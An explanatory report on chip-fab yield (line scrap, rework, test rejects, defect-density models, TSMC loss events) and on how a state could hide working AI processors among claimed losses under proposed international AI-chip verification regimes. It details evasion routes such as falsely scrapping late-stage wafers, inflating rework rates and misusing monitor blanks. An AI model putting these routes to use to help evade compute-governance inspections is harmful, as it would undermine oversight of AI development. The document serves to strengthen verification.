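# Yield uncertainty and undeclared chip production: how much output could be hidden in claimed losses

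## What a chip count at a declared factory has to establish

Yield is the share of the chips a factory starts that work when finished. It is always below 100 per cent. A chip factory, or fab, prints many copies of one circuit on each silicon wafer, and dust, misalignment and flaws in the materials ruin some of them. Yield mainly affects the manufacturer's costs, but it also matters for arms control, at least on paper, because several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence depend on knowing how many AI chips exist and where they are. Training the largest AI systems takes thousands of these chips. A count of new chips has to start at the fabs, and it leaves out any chip that a fab reports as a failure, whether or not the chip really failed.

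### One month at an assumed fab

Suppose a state that has joined such an agreement reports the existence and output of one of its fabs, making it a declared fab. In one month the fab starts 10,000 wafers. Each wafer has room for 60 large AI processors of about 8 square centimetres each, so the month's wafers could yield at most 600,000 processors. The fab declares 330,000 finished chips. An inspector has confirmed the number of wafers and counted the chips, and must now decide whether the other 270,000 processors were lost, as the fab claims.

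These figures are assumptions, chosen to be roughly plausible for a big chip on a standard 300-millimetre wafer and to give round numbers. For simplicity, the example follows one month's wafer starts to the end of the line and assumes that each finished chip contains one processor. Wafers actually spend months in the line, so a real account would have to match each month's chips with earlier starts and include the wafers still in process.

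Each blank wafer that enters the line counts as one wafer start. Wafers travel in lots, commonly of 25, and each lot goes through many hundreds of steps. Machines deposit a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the exposed areas, implant impurities and polish the surface flat, then repeat the process for the next layer. Sometimes a wafer breaks, or a machine drifts out of tolerance and ruins a whole lot before anyone notices. The fab then removes the wafers as scrap. These are the first losses from the count, and each scrapped wafer removes sixty potential chips. The line yield is the share of started wafers that reach the end of the line. At an assumed line yield of 95 per cent, 9,500 of 10,000 started wafers finish.

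Each rectangular circuit on a finished wafer is a die. At electrical test, a machine touches fine needles to the die's contacts, runs a series of checks and records the result on a map of the wafer. A die recorded as failing is a reject, and the share that pass is the die yield. Large processors tend to lose most of their output at this point because a bigger die has more area for a defect to land on, a relation that yield models express as formulas. The example assumes a die yield of 60 per cent. A reject usually looks exactly like the good die next to it, so anyone without a tester has to rely on the fab's database to identify it. A failed die may also still be usable. Designers build in spare parts, and a die with a few faulty blocks may still run as a slower product, so the pass mark is partly a commercial decision.

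A saw then cuts the wafer apart, and the good dies go to packaging, often at a different site. Packaging an AI processor involves mounting the die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory such chips depend on, and testing the assembly again. A few good dies crack during cutting or fail after assembly. A finished chip with a serial number that an inspector could enter in a register exists only after these steps.

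| Stage | Dies entering | Recorded as lost | Dies remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer processing | 600,000 | 30,000 (on 500 scrapped wafers) | 570,000 |
| Electrical test | 570,000 | 228,000 | 342,000 |
| Cutting, packaging and final test | 342,000 | 12,000 | 330,000 |

Small differences in the rates amount to many chips. If the true die yield were 61 per cent and the fab reported 60, the difference would be 5,700 working dies in one month.

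### Proposals for monitoring production

The case for counting chips at the fab is that few fabs make advanced AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the number below 20. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gave a similar figure and thought it might be "relatively straightforward" to establish how many chips are made worldwide by monitoring the production lines, for instance with continuous video of the key machines, much as inspectors monitor plants that make nuclear fuel.

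*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that favours halting the most advanced AI development. Article VI of the draft puts an international technical body in charge of monitoring chip production, from the fabrication of processors and high-bandwidth memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, until the chips are in a declared data centre. Where tracking is not feasible, production of AI chips has to stop. The same article lets the agreement's governing council cap annual production. Under a cap, a fab that understates its output may be exceeding the cap as well as breaking the reporting rules. The draft leaves the methods of monitoring to an annex that does not yet exist.

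Other proposals are briefer. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists fab inspections as a way to check, for example, that a fab makes no more than an agreed maximum. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) has inspectors make random visits to check whether the lines are making unregistered AI chips. Scher and Thiergart add inventory audits, cameras and interviews with employees. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found that six track chip production, only three include fab inspections, and four track production without inspecting the fabs.

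An appendix to Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, comes closest to addressing the inspector's problem. It lists ways a state might obtain secret AI chips, including declaring its chip-making machines honestly but lying about how much they make. To counter this, Baker suggests instruments on the machines or their power supply, checks on what the fab buys, and permanent monitoring of everything that leaves the site. Baker presents these as evidence that methods with nuclear precedents could work, and says explicitly that they are not a policy suggestion.

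At the fab with 270,000 missing processors, instruments on the machines would confirm the 10,000 wafer starts and should expose any wafer that the fab wrote off as scrap but kept processing. They cannot tell a good die from a bad one. Purchasing checks help even less, because a fab that hides working dies among its rejects has bought exactly the wafers and chemicals it declared. The verification scheme was built to catch extra production, but there is none in this case, because the fab's records are wrong only about which dies work.

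That means verification depends mostly on inspecting what leaves the factory. Scher and colleagues cite as precedent the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors at designated plants weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to hold a relevant missile. Dies are harder to detect this way. A die of the assumed size and the usual wafer thickness weighs about a gram and a half, so the 5,700 dies in one percentage point of yield would weigh roughly 8 kilograms and take up less than four litres. Rejected dies also routinely leave fabs as waste, so a crate of dies labelled as scrap would match the paperwork, and an inspector would need a tester, or some other evidence, to tell whether they were really rejects.

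Physical limits on capacity also can't show whether a declared chip count is true. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors could use a fab's floor area, or its number of lithography machines (which print the patterns), to bound how many chips it could make. That is useful against a fab that claims to be small. In the example, though, the bound would be 600,000 processors or more, so a declared count of 330,000 could be either honest or dishonest. The evasion that Wasil and colleagues list for fab inspections is hidden manufacturing capability. Reporting good chips from visible machines as losses is a different method, and probably easier to attempt.

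### The die that never becomes a registered chip

Koopmanschap and Barten make the strongest claim for production tracking. In the regime they describe, every new AI chip in scope is observed from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled facility. They call this "in principle threshold-agnostic", meaning it should keep working however few chips it takes to break the agreement. They concede that as that number falls, theft in transit gets easier and secret fabs become more feasible, but they see no cluster size at which the tracking itself fails.

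Whether that is right depends on when a die starts to count as a chip. Shavit's scheme records a chip's identity in the ownership directory when the chip reaches its final owner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have fabs report their production volumes to a registry, and its chain of custody covers chips "after manufacture". A die that fails testing reaches neither point, because it has no final owner and is not recorded as manufactured.

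Shavit recognizes part of this problem. The scheme requires secure transport for wafers, and later for dies, on the way to cutting and packaging, and it holds the most recent holder responsible for any that go missing. But this rule doesn't catch false rejects, because they are accounted for in the records that the inspector doubts.

A rule in Article V of the draft treaty could close the gap. It counts broken or defective AI chips as working until the technical body has certified their destruction, and it forbids destroying chips without oversight. If the rule also covered dies on the wafer, a fab could no longer remove a die from the count by declaring it defective. The draft does not specify whether it does. Article V deals with gathering existing chips into monitored data centres, and the definition of an AI chip for production purposes is also left for the annex. If the rule applied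 in the example, inspectors would have to oversee the destruction of 270,000 dies a month, including some that the fab's engineers would want to keep and dissect to find out what went wrong. Baker has a comparable provision for chips at the end of their lives, with inspectors present while a facility destroys them, because a state might falsely report that it had melted them down. A state could make the same false report about newly made dies.

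The claim that tracking works at any threshold depends on a demanding condition. The account must follow each die from when the fab prints it until it is registered as a chip or destroyed in front of a witness. If the account starts with the dies that passed, the rest can only be estimated, and the error in that estimate grows with the fab's output. A small enough number of missing chips will then go unnoticed. Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with this problem, and call the shortfall between recorded and actual stock "material unaccounted for."

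A bare die needs two more things to become an AI chip: high-bandwidth memory, which Koopmanschap and Barten note only three firms make, and a kind of advanced packaging that TSMC of Taiwan dominates. A state that hid working dies among its reported rejects would have to obtain both unnoticed. This makes cheating harder, and it is a good reason to count memory and packaged chips as well as dies. But the state could store the dies until it had packaging of its own. Memory makers and packaging plants also report losses, which an inspector has to either take on trust or test.

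### Chance and ignorance

When the fab reports that 40 per cent of its dies failed, an inspector can ask how much that figure would vary by chance in an honest fab, and what an honest figure would have been. Both kinds of doubt are loosely called yield uncertainty, but they differ enormously in size.

If each of the 570,000 tested dies independently had a 60 per cent chance of passing, the number of good dies would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 370, or less than a tenth of a percentage point of yield. Real defects cluster on particular wafers and lots, so the true spread is wider than this small baseline. If the inspector knows only that a fab of this kind should achieve a die yield between 55 and 65 per cent, which is also an assumption, the range of possible good dies spans 57,000.

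Over twelve such months, the standard deviation from luck grows to about 1,300 dies, because good and bad months partly cancel. The range from uncertainty about the average yield grows to 684,000, because that error is the same every month. A fab that overstated its failures by the same few points from its first day would produce a steady record, with no sudden drop to detect.

Outsiders don't know a fab's yield level largely because manufacturers keep it secret. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an Oxford study of whether buyers can trust the hardware they receive, recommends neutral third-party verifiers and privacy-preserving ways of sharing data to get around the industry's secrecy. The study is about tampering, but an inspector counting chips faces the same problem. More months of the fab's own figures would help the inspector measure how much its yield varies by chance, but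 the inspector needs evidence other than the fab's records to learn the level.

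## Wafers lost before testing: scrap, rework and non-product runs

The assumed fab's 500 scrapped wafers account for only 30,000 of its 270,000 missing processors, but the fab can report such a loss at any of several hundred steps. If it reported a sound wafer as scrap and then finished it, the wafer would carry about 36 working dies at the assumed die yield of 60 per cent. Each percentage point of line yield is 100 wafers, or about 3,600 working dies.

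### How wafers leave the line

Leachman's *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (2014), course notes from the University of California at Berkeley, divides line losses into physical damage and mis-processing. Damage comes mostly from mishandling, as when a robot arm clips the edge of a wafer. Mis-processing covers skipped or repeated steps, wrong recipes and machines that have drifted out of control. A mis-processed wafer, unlike a broken one, may look normal. The fab can catch it at an inspection along the line, but these inspections typically cover only a sample of wafers. It can also catch it at the parametric test, an electrical check of special test patterns just before the wafer leaves for die testing. Some mis-processing escapes both and turns up later as failed dies, so two fabs with the same faults can report different line yields if one inspects more.

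Contamination can do more damage, because one bad batch of a chemical may affect hundreds of lots before anyone notices a fall in yield. Waiting can also damage wafers. After some steps the bare surface slowly oxidises or takes up moisture, so the fab sets a time limit for starting the next step. If a machine breaks down and a lot overruns the limit, its wafers need extra cleaning or are scrapped. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), a doctoral thesis with data from a fab in Reutlingen, Germany, lists long waits and rework among the reasons why lots go through different numbers of steps.

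Scrapping a wafer is partly a matter of judgement. *A Constraint-based Systems Approach to Line Yield Improvement in Semiconductor Wafer Fabrication* (Menon, 1994), a thesis based on an internship at Intel, includes the questionnaire that Menon sent to Intel's fabs. Menon asked who could scrap a wafer, whether the limits were well defined, and whether a wafer outside them was always scrapped or was sometimes quarantined or sent on to later tests. Menon also asked whether scrapped production wafers became engineering wafers, and whether the fab had a procedure for "upgrading wafers back into production".

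A fab can have good commercial reasons for such a procedure, but it can also hide chips from a chip count. A wafer can be recorded as scrap, used as engineering material for a few weeks, and then returned with sixty dies that the account has already written off. Only an account that tracks each wafer by serial number would reveal this. Menon also asked whether staff could record the true cause of a loss without fear of discipline. If they can't, even an honest fab's records of why it lost wafers may be wrong.

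### Small losses over hundreds of steps

Let *y*₁ be the share of wafers entering the first step that leave it still in production, *y*₂ the same share for the second step, and so on through *n* steps. The line yield is then

*Y* = *y*₁ × *y*₂ × … × *y*ₙ

Multiplying the step yields gives the exact overall yield, because the wafers that leave one step enter the next. If every step has the same yield *y*, the formula reduces to *Y* = *y*ⁿ.

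For a realistic *n*, *Learning to Optimize Capacity Planning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) describes SMT2020, a simulated fab that researchers use to test scheduling methods. It has 1,314 machines, and its products take between 242 and 583 steps. Applying the formula to those two lengths gives:

| Average loss per step | Line yield after 242 steps | Line yield after 583 steps |
|---|---|---|
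| 1 wafer in 1,000 | 78.5% | 55.8% |
| 1 wafer in 10,000 | 97.6% | 94.3% |
| 1 wafer in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.4% |

To reach a line yield of 95 per cent over 583 steps, a fab can lose on average only one wafer in about 11,400 at each step. An inspector would therefore find it hard to estimate line yield by watching a few steps closely. Suppose the true loss is 9 wafers in 100,000 per step and the fab claims 10. Over the whole line, the false claim adds about 55 wafers a month to reported scrap, and those wafers could hold 2,000 working dies. But a typical step handles fewer than 10,000 wafers in that month and should lose about one under either figure.

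Losses also come in clumps, because a wrong recipe tends to ruin all 25 wafers in a lot. If each of the 10,000 wafers had an independent 5 per cent chance of being scrapped, the monthly total would have a standard deviation of about 22 wafers. If wafers were scrapped at the same rate but only in whole lots, it would be about 109. Real fabs presumably fall between the two, apart from the occasional disaster, so a single month with 600 or 700 scrapped wafers is weak evidence of cheating.

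The step at which a fab says it lost a wafer also matters. Menon criticised Intel for ranking its line yield problems by the number of wafers lost, because a wafer gains value as it uses up time on the machines that limit the fab's output. An inspector has a similar reason to care about the step. A wafer scrapped at step 20 is close to a blank, and secretly finishing it would take hundreds more steps, which should not appear in the machines' logs if it was really scrapped. A wafer reported as scrap at step 570 of 583 already has an almost complete and genuine history, so false claims would be safest near the end of the line.

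### What fabs disclose about line yield

Few public figures exist for line yield, and no published benchmark supports the assumed 95 per cent. Menon collected line yield data from Intel's fabs but left the table comparing nine of them blank because the answers were confidential. Line yield also got less attention than other kinds of yield; studies inside Intel had found that adding capacity or improving die yield increased output more than improving line yield did.

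The best-known attempt to compare companies was Berkeley's Competitive Semiconductor Manufacturing programme, which surveyed fabs around the world from 1991 to 2000. Leachman's notes reproduce some of its yield histories, drawn from 11 companies together with a later survey. Yields differed so much between companies that a chart of them all was too confusing to read, so Leachman plotted three or four representative companies for each generation of technology. The curves show die yield multiplied by the share of wafers that survive die testing. They leave out wafers scrapped earlier in the line and stop in 2002.

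Newer comparisons exist, but they aren't public. SEMI, an industry association, runs an annual benchmark covering more than 200 measures of fab operations and shares the survey results only with participants. This is partly encouraging for an inspector, because fabs evidently can report their operations in a common format when they get something in return.

A published line yield would still need a definition. Menon's table has separate rows for monitor wafers, engineering wafers, wafers on which every die failed, and losses from natural disasters, because each fab might or might not count them. Suppose that of its 500 lost wafers the example fab scrapped 300 in ordinary production, used 150 for engineering work and lost 50 in a power failure. Counting all of them, its line yield is 95 per cent. If it leaves out the engineering wafers and the power failure, its line yield rises to 96.9 per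 cent (9,500 of 9,800), although it has finished the same number of wafers.

### Two large scrap events at TSMC

On 19 January 2019 TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, discovered contaminated wafers at its Fab 14B. TSMC (2019) traced the problem to a batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, in which a foreign polymer had formed. Staff noticed the contamination only when wafer yields deviated from normal. TSMC expected to lose about US$550 million of revenue that quarter and to make up the scrapped wafers in the next. It reported a loss of NT$3.4 billion, roughly US$110 million at the time, in its 2019 annual report.

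Neither document gives a number of wafers. AnandTech's *TSMC's Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident* says press reports ranged from 10,000 to 30,000, and TSMC never confirmed either figure. An outsider can't work out the number from the missing revenue either. That revenue comes to between US$18,000 and US$55,000 per wafer if 10,000 to 30,000 were lost, but it would equal 110,000 wafers at an assumed price of US$5,000 each. The accounts are good evidence that TSMC suffered a large loss, but they don't establish the number of wafers lost to within a factor of ten.

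An inspector could have looked for more evidence. The chemical supplier should have had records of the batch, and perhaps a sample, and the scrapped wafers should have carried traces of the polymer. TSMC agreed replacement schedules with each affected customer, so the customers knew what had not arrived, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate for TSMC.

None of that would have shown that every scrapped wafer was useless. TSMC scrapped more wafers than it had first estimated, to protect the quality of its deliveries. A wafer with a poor yield usually still has some good dies, so TSMC probably destroyed some working circuits. That is sensible for a foundry with a reputation to keep, but a fab under a production cap could give the same reason for writing off wafers it meant to use.

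The earthquake that struck southern Taiwan on 21 January 2025 left more evidence outside the company. Seismometers recorded a magnitude of 6.4. *Initial Assessment Shows Minimal Impact on Taiwan’s Tainan Wafer Fabs* (2025), published the same day by the market research firm TrendForce, reported strong shaking at fabs belonging to TSMC and its competitor UMC. Both companies had evacuated staff and shut down equipment, and there was debris inside the furnaces, according to the report. TSMC (2025) confirmed that it had to scrap "a certain number of wafers in process" and estimated its loss at NT$5.3 billion after insurance.

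Again, there was no official count. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* gave an early figure of up to 20,000 wafers. Three days after the earthquake, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expects Fab 18 Recovery by Jan. 23* (2025) cited Taiwanese press estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 damaged wafers at Fab 18, which makes some of TSMC's most advanced chips, and over 30,000 more at the older Fab 14. For a sense of scale, if the Fab 18 wafers had carried the processor in the example, the difference between 25,000 and 30,000 wafers would be 180,000 working dies, more than half of what the assumed fab declares in a month.

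The financial loss is easier to check. According to TSMC's *TSM Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), the earthquake reduced the quarter's gross margin by 0.6 percentage points. TSMC (2025) reported revenue of NT$839.25 billion for the same quarter, and 0.6 per cent of that is about NT$5.0 billion, which fits the earlier estimate. But all of these numbers came from TSMC. The insurer would be a better source, because it pays according to the damage and has good reason to dispute an inflated claim. Sales figures would have misled an inspector, because revenue was US$25.53 billion, slightly above the middle of TSMC's US$25 billion to US$25.8 billion forecast, even though the company had warned that it would fall near the lower end.

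An earthquake's strength also doesn't reliably indicate how many wafers it should have ruined. TSMC's 2024 annual report put its losses from the April 2024 earthquake at only about NT$3 billion, although TrendForce gave the magnitude as 7.1. Distance and depth matter as much as magnitude. After another large earthquake in December 2025, TrendForce's *7.0 Quake Hits* (2025) cited reports of broken quartz furnace tubes and damage to the quartz racks that hold wafers inside the furnaces. Such debris would help an inspector because a furnace holds a limited number of wafers, so the number of damaged racks puts a rough upper limit on how many were lost there.

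Some of the damage takes months to appear. An earthquake stopped TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, in July 2026. The Korean reporters 권 and 황 (2026) pointed out in *TSMC 日 구마모토 강진 여파…삼성·SK 공급망도 촉각* that a wafer usually takes four to five months to finish, so checking the effect on yield would also take a long time. A fab could honestly attribute a bad test result in November to the July earthquake, and an inspector would find that hard to refute.

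Computer failures are even harder for an inspector to verify, because they may leave little physical damage and can interrupt the machine logs the inspector would want to check. In August 2018, a virus outbreak disrupted TSMC's production for about three days and cost it NT$2.6 billion.

### Wafers that the fab never meant to sell

Fabs also process many wafers that are not intended as products. Monitor wafers, mostly blanks, go through a single machine so that engineers can measure what it does, such as the thickness of the film it deposits. Short-loop wafers go through only part of the production sequence. Engineering wafers are for experiments. Qualification wafers test whether a machine is fit for production after a repair, or whether a new process is ready.

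There is no settled figure for how many such wafers a fab needs. When a subscriber asked about typical ratios of test wafers, FabTime (2024), a newsletter for fab managers, referred readers to an informal survey on an engineer's blog. The number also changes with business conditions. During the 2021 chip shortage, Jose Garcia of the chipmaker Maxim Integrated said that engineers find ways to run fewer qualifications when supply is tight (FabTime, 2021). For an inspector, this means that a fab can honestly use many more of these wafers in a slack year than in a busy one.

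Suppose the example fab uses 2,000 blanks a month for such work, on top of its 10,000 declared starts. If it secretly made AI processors on 200 of those blanks and all 200 reached the end of the line, they would yield about 7,200 working dies, more than the fab could hide by understating its die yield by one percentage point. An inspector who counts only from declared product starts would miss these wafers, so the count has to begin with every blank wafer delivered to the site.

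Machine records would help to identify production wafers mislabelled as monitor wafers, because a genuine monitor wafer doesn't go through the lithography machines sixty times. Fabs already hold this data in a usable form. FabTime's software, for instance, divides wafer movements into production, engineering and test, although the fab assigns the labels. Engineering wafers are harder to check, because some legitimately go through the whole process and end up with working chips on them.

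### Rework and the machine time it explains

Successful rework doesn't reduce the number of wafers that leave the line. If the printed pattern is out of place or the wrong size, and the fab notices before etching it into the layer below, it can strip off the photoresist, apply a new coat and print the layer again. According to FabTime, staff usually split the faulty wafers into a "child" lot and send it back through lithography, while the rest of the original lot waits or goes ahead.

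Rework can still hide extra production. A large fab might start 50,000 wafers a month, print 60 layers on each and have to repeat 2 per cent of the printing. If each layer printed on one wafer counts as one exposure, the fab needs 50,000 × 60, or 3 million, exposures a month for its declared output. Rework adds 60,000 exposures, enough to print all 60 layers on another 1,000 wafers.

The number of layers cancels out of this calculation, so a false rework rate of 2 per cent always covers the lithography for 2 per cent more wafers. In the example fab that is 200 wafers, or again about 7,200 working dies if they all reach the end of the line. Only the untrue part of the claim counts, so a fab that repeats 1 per cent of its exposures but reports 2 per cent can cover half as many extra wafers.

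Purchase records and meters on the lithography machines cannot distinguish a hidden wafer from genuine rework, because both use the same amount of photoresist and machine time. FabTime also notes that the industry's standard measure of equipment effectiveness combines rework and scrap in a single quality loss, so an inspector who received only that measure could not separate them.

Ordinary lithography rework repeats exposures but uses almost none of the etching, implants, new films and polishing that a hidden wafer needs. An inspector who compared counts from the lithography and etching machines would therefore expect honest rework to raise the first and leave the second nearly unchanged, and hidden wafers to raise both. Honest rework should also be concentrated on the layers that are hardest to print, whereas a hidden wafer needs every layer once. Under some proposals, inspectors would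 watch only the lithography machines, because they are few and expensive, but they could not then make the comparison with etching. A producer would also need blank wafers to make the hidden ones, and could take them from the blanks listed as monitors.

FabTime gives no typical rework rate, but it explains why managers try to keep the rate down. In its example, a machine spends 10 hours a day on new work and 2 on rework. Without those 2 hours, the average time a lot spends at the machine would fall from 4 times the bare processing time to about 2.7 times. A fab that reported heavy rework year after year would be claiming to tolerate such delays, and an inspector could reasonably ask what its engineers had done to reduce them.

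### What should be left over

Most of these losses leave something behind, though what remains varies a good deal in how much it can prove.

| Kind of loss | What an honest fab should be able to show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Breakage | Fragments of the right total weight, some with a readable serial mark | Whether the fab broke the wafer by accident |
| Processing error | A whole wafer, patterned up to the faulty step, and matching machine logs | Whether the error ruined every die |
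| Contamination | Wafers with residue on them, and samples of the suspect material | How many dies would have worked |
| Too long a wait | A whole wafer and the times of its last two steps | Whether the delay did any harm |
| Monitoring and qualification | Blanks with films or partial patterns | How many runs each blank served |
| Engineering work | Whole or cut-up wafers, some with complete circuits | Whether the missing pieces worked |
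| Rework | Failed measurements and repeated exposures of the same wafer in the logs | Whether the fab invented the entries |

A 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 128 grams, so the example fab's 500 lost wafers should leave about 64 kilograms of silicon each month, little enough to store in a cupboard. But a fab has no commercial reason to keep most of it for long, and once the scrap goes to a recycler, the inspector can check only the paperwork. A requirement to keep the scrap would therefore have to take effect before the first month's account began.

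## Dies lost at test: how yield is modelled and how far it varies

Electrical test accounts for 228,000 of the assumed fab's missing dies, far more than scrap does. Engineers have had formulas for predicting such losses since the 1960s, and an inspector could use them to check a fab's claims. But the formulas need inputs that usually only the fab has, and for a die as big as an AI processor, a small error in those inputs greatly changes the predicted loss.

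### Random defects

The simplest model assumes that a single killer defect, a flaw serious enough to break the circuit, makes a die fail, and that killer defects land at random. Let *A* be the area of the die in square centimetres and *D* the defect density, the average number of killer defects per square centimetre. The average die then has *AD* of them. Now divide the die into *n* equal patches, each too small to hold two defects. Each patch has a chance *AD*/*n* of containing one, and the die works only if every patch is clean:

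*Y* = (1 − *AD*/*n*)ⁿ

As the patches shrink and *n* grows, this approaches

*Y* = exp(−*AD*)

where exp(*x*) means the number 2.718… raised to the power *x*. Engineers call this the Poisson model, after the probability distribution for counts of rare, independent events.

At the example fab, a die yield of 60 per cent on an 8 cm² die implies a defect density of −ln(0.6)/8, or about 0.064 per square centimetre. The 60 dies on a wafer then have about 31 killer defects in total, but only 24 dies fail, because some have more than one defect.

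To see how sensitive the yield is, differentiate the formula with respect to *D*. The result is −*A* × *Y*, so a small change Δ*D* in defect density changes the yield by a relative amount

Δ*Y*/*Y* ≈ −*A* × Δ*D*

The same error in *D* therefore matters about eight times more for an 8 cm² AI processor than for a 1 cm² phone chip:

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² phone chip | Yield of an 8 cm² AI processor |
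|---|---|---|
| 0.064 | 93.8% | 60.0% |
| 0.074 | 92.9% | 55.4% |
| Relative fall | 1.0% | 7.7% |

In the example, the extra 0.01 defects per square centimetre ruins about 26,000 dies a month. An inspector who knew only that the fab's defect density was within 0.01 of 0.064 could place its yield between 55 and 65 per cent. The example assumed the same range for an inspector who knew only what kind of fab it was.

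Epoch AI, a research group, used the Poisson relation in a 2026 analysis of the Chinese company Huawei. It assumed that a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip yields 70 per cent. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die would yield 12 per cent.

### Clustered defects

That second figure is probably too low, because real defects cluster. A scratch may run across several dies, and a dirty machine may contaminate one lot but not the next. For a given average density, clustering raises the yield, because additional killer defects on a die that has already failed cause no further loss. Suppose half the example fab's wafers had no killer defects and the other half had twice the usual number. The average density would be unchanged, but the clean wafers would yield 100 per cent and the dirty ones 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6), for an average of 68 per cent instead of 60.

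Murphy (1964), in *Cost-size optima of monolithic integrated circuits*, dealt with this by letting the defect density vary from chip to chip. If *f*(*x*) describes how often a chip comes from a region with density *x*, the average yield is

*Y* = ∫ exp(−*Ax*) *f*(*x*) d*x*

and everything depends on the shape of *f*. Murphy, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, chose a triangle that rises from zero to a peak at the average density *D* and falls back to zero at 2*D*. Seeds, another early researcher, chose an exponential distribution, in which most regions are fairly clean and a few are very dirty.

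Charles Stapper of IBM replaced these guesses with data. Stapper (1973), in *Defect density distribution for LSI yield calculations*, found that measured defect densities appeared to follow gamma distributions, a flexible family of lopsided curves. Putting a gamma distribution into Murphy's integral gives the negative binomial model:

*Y* = (1 + *AD*/*a*)^(−*a*)

A small value of the cluster parameter *a* means that defects are heavily clustered, and as *a* grows the formula approaches the Poisson model. Stapper's *On a composite model to the IC yield problem* (1975) showed that the two-parameter formula fitted a well-known set of yield data as well as a rival model with more parameters. *Integrated circuit yield statistics* (Stapper, Armstrong and Saji, 1983) derived a general theory that includes many of the earlier models. According to Semiconductor Digest, a trade magazine, the American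 industry's 1997 technology roadmap adopted the negative binomial formula.

Murphy's triangular approximation fell out of favour. *On Murphy´s yield integral* (Stapper, 1991) showed that there was an exact solution for a bell curve of defect densities, which people had assumed could only be approximated with a triangle. But Leachman's course notes describe the triangular version as a common choice when a fab has no data to estimate *a*.

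The table applies four models to two cases. In the first, the example fab's 8 cm² die has 0.064 defects per square centimetre. The second repeats Epoch AI's exercise, starting with each model from a 137 mm² chip that yields 70 per cent.

| Model | Formula for *Y* | Yield of the example die | Predicted yield at 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | exp(−*AD*) | 60% | 12% |
| Murphy | ((1 − exp(−*AD*)) / *AD*)² | 61% | 17% |
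| Negative binomial, *a* = 2 | (1 + *AD*/2)^(−2) | 63% | 22% |
| Seeds | 1 / (1 + *AD*) | 66% | 29% |

So the choice of formula alone more than doubles the predicted yield of the 800 mm² die. The models differ less in the example, where the average die has fewer than one defect. Leachman considers the Poisson model accurate in that range. That may be good enough for planning production, but it isn't for counting chips, because the Poisson and Seeds results differ by about 35,000 dies a month.

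The true gap could be wider. Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Rudnev, in *Multilevel Clustering Fault Model for IC Manufacture*, give a typical range for *a* of about 0.3 to 7. Over that range the example die would yield between 61 and 74 per cent, a difference of about 75,000 dies a month, even if the inspector knew the average defect density exactly. A fab can estimate *a* from its own defect counts as *a* = μ²/(σ² − μ), where μ is the mean number of defects per die and σ² the variance. An outsider who knows only the yield and the die area can't work out both *a* and *D*.

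Clustering also reduces the effect of die size. In the negative binomial model, the relative sensitivity of yield to *D* is *A*/(1 + *AD*/*a*) instead of *A*. With *a* = 2, an error in defect density therefore has 6.6 times as large a relative effect on yield for the AI processor as for the phone chip. In the Seeds model, the effect is 5.6 times as large.

Later data support Stapper's side of the argument. *Yield Prediction for Integrated Circuits Manufacturing Through Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling* fitted several models to wafer maps from an industrial partner and found that the Poisson model consistently underestimated the true yield. An inspector who relied on the Poisson model would expect too few good dies, and so be too ready to believe a fab that claimed heavy losses.

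### Variation within wafers, between lots and over time

Some of the variation depends on a die's position on the wafer. Films tend to be uneven near the rim, so dies there fail more often. Leachman's notes include a map of die yield by position, averaged over 755 wafers of one product. The mean yield was 43 per cent, but the best position reached 57 per cent. In a survey of fabs in 2002 and 2003, the average yield over a whole wafer ranged from 85 to 99 per cent of the yield in the middle.

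Engineers call losses with such a recognisable pattern systematic, and often write the yield as *Y* = *Y*ₛ × exp(−*AD*), where *Y*ₛ is the share of dies that survive the systematic problems. To separate systematic from random losses, they can treat each pair of neighbouring dies on a wafer map as one die of twice the area, which works only if both halves work. Groups of three, four and more give further points on a curve of yield against area. The loss that remains when they extend the curve back to zero area is systematic. Another method compares the average yield with the yield at the best positions. Leachman used this on 11 products from five companies and found that systematic losses were larger than random ones in eight of them, so a formula based only on random defects would miss most of the loss in those products.

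Published measurements of the variation from wafer to wafer are scarcer. Leachman shows a histogram of wafer yields with a long tail of bad wafers, which random defects alone would not produce, and reports that the first wafer in a lot sometimes does worse than the rest. Bogdanov and colleagues propose a model that splits the variance in the number of faults into a random part and separate terms for regions of a wafer, wafers in a lot, and lots. A fab could use it to measure each term from its own data, but the paper's example uses invented numbers.

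The evidence for differences between lots is better. Working with IBM, Baron, Takken and colleagues analysed nearly 1,000 lots and millions of chips in *Factorial Analysis and Forecasting of Integrated-Circuit Yield* (2004). Some chips had failed without any visible defect, and the model needed a separate term for each lot to account for them. The inspection data also had large gaps, since many wafers had been inspected at only one layer and few at more than three quarters of their layers. An inspector therefore can't expect an honest fab to identify a defect on every rejected chip.

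How much the monthly total of good dies varies depends heavily on whether yield varies between lots, between wafers or within each wafer. The example fab's 9,500 finished wafers make up 380 lots. Suppose the average yields of those lots differed with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The month's count of good dies would then have a standard deviation of about 2,900, nearly eight times the 370 expected if dies failed independently. If the same 10 points of variation arose separately in each wafer, it would largely cancel out over 9,500 wafers and contribute a standard deviation of only about 600. A fixed pattern across the wafer adds almost nothing, because every month's output contains the same share of edge dies.

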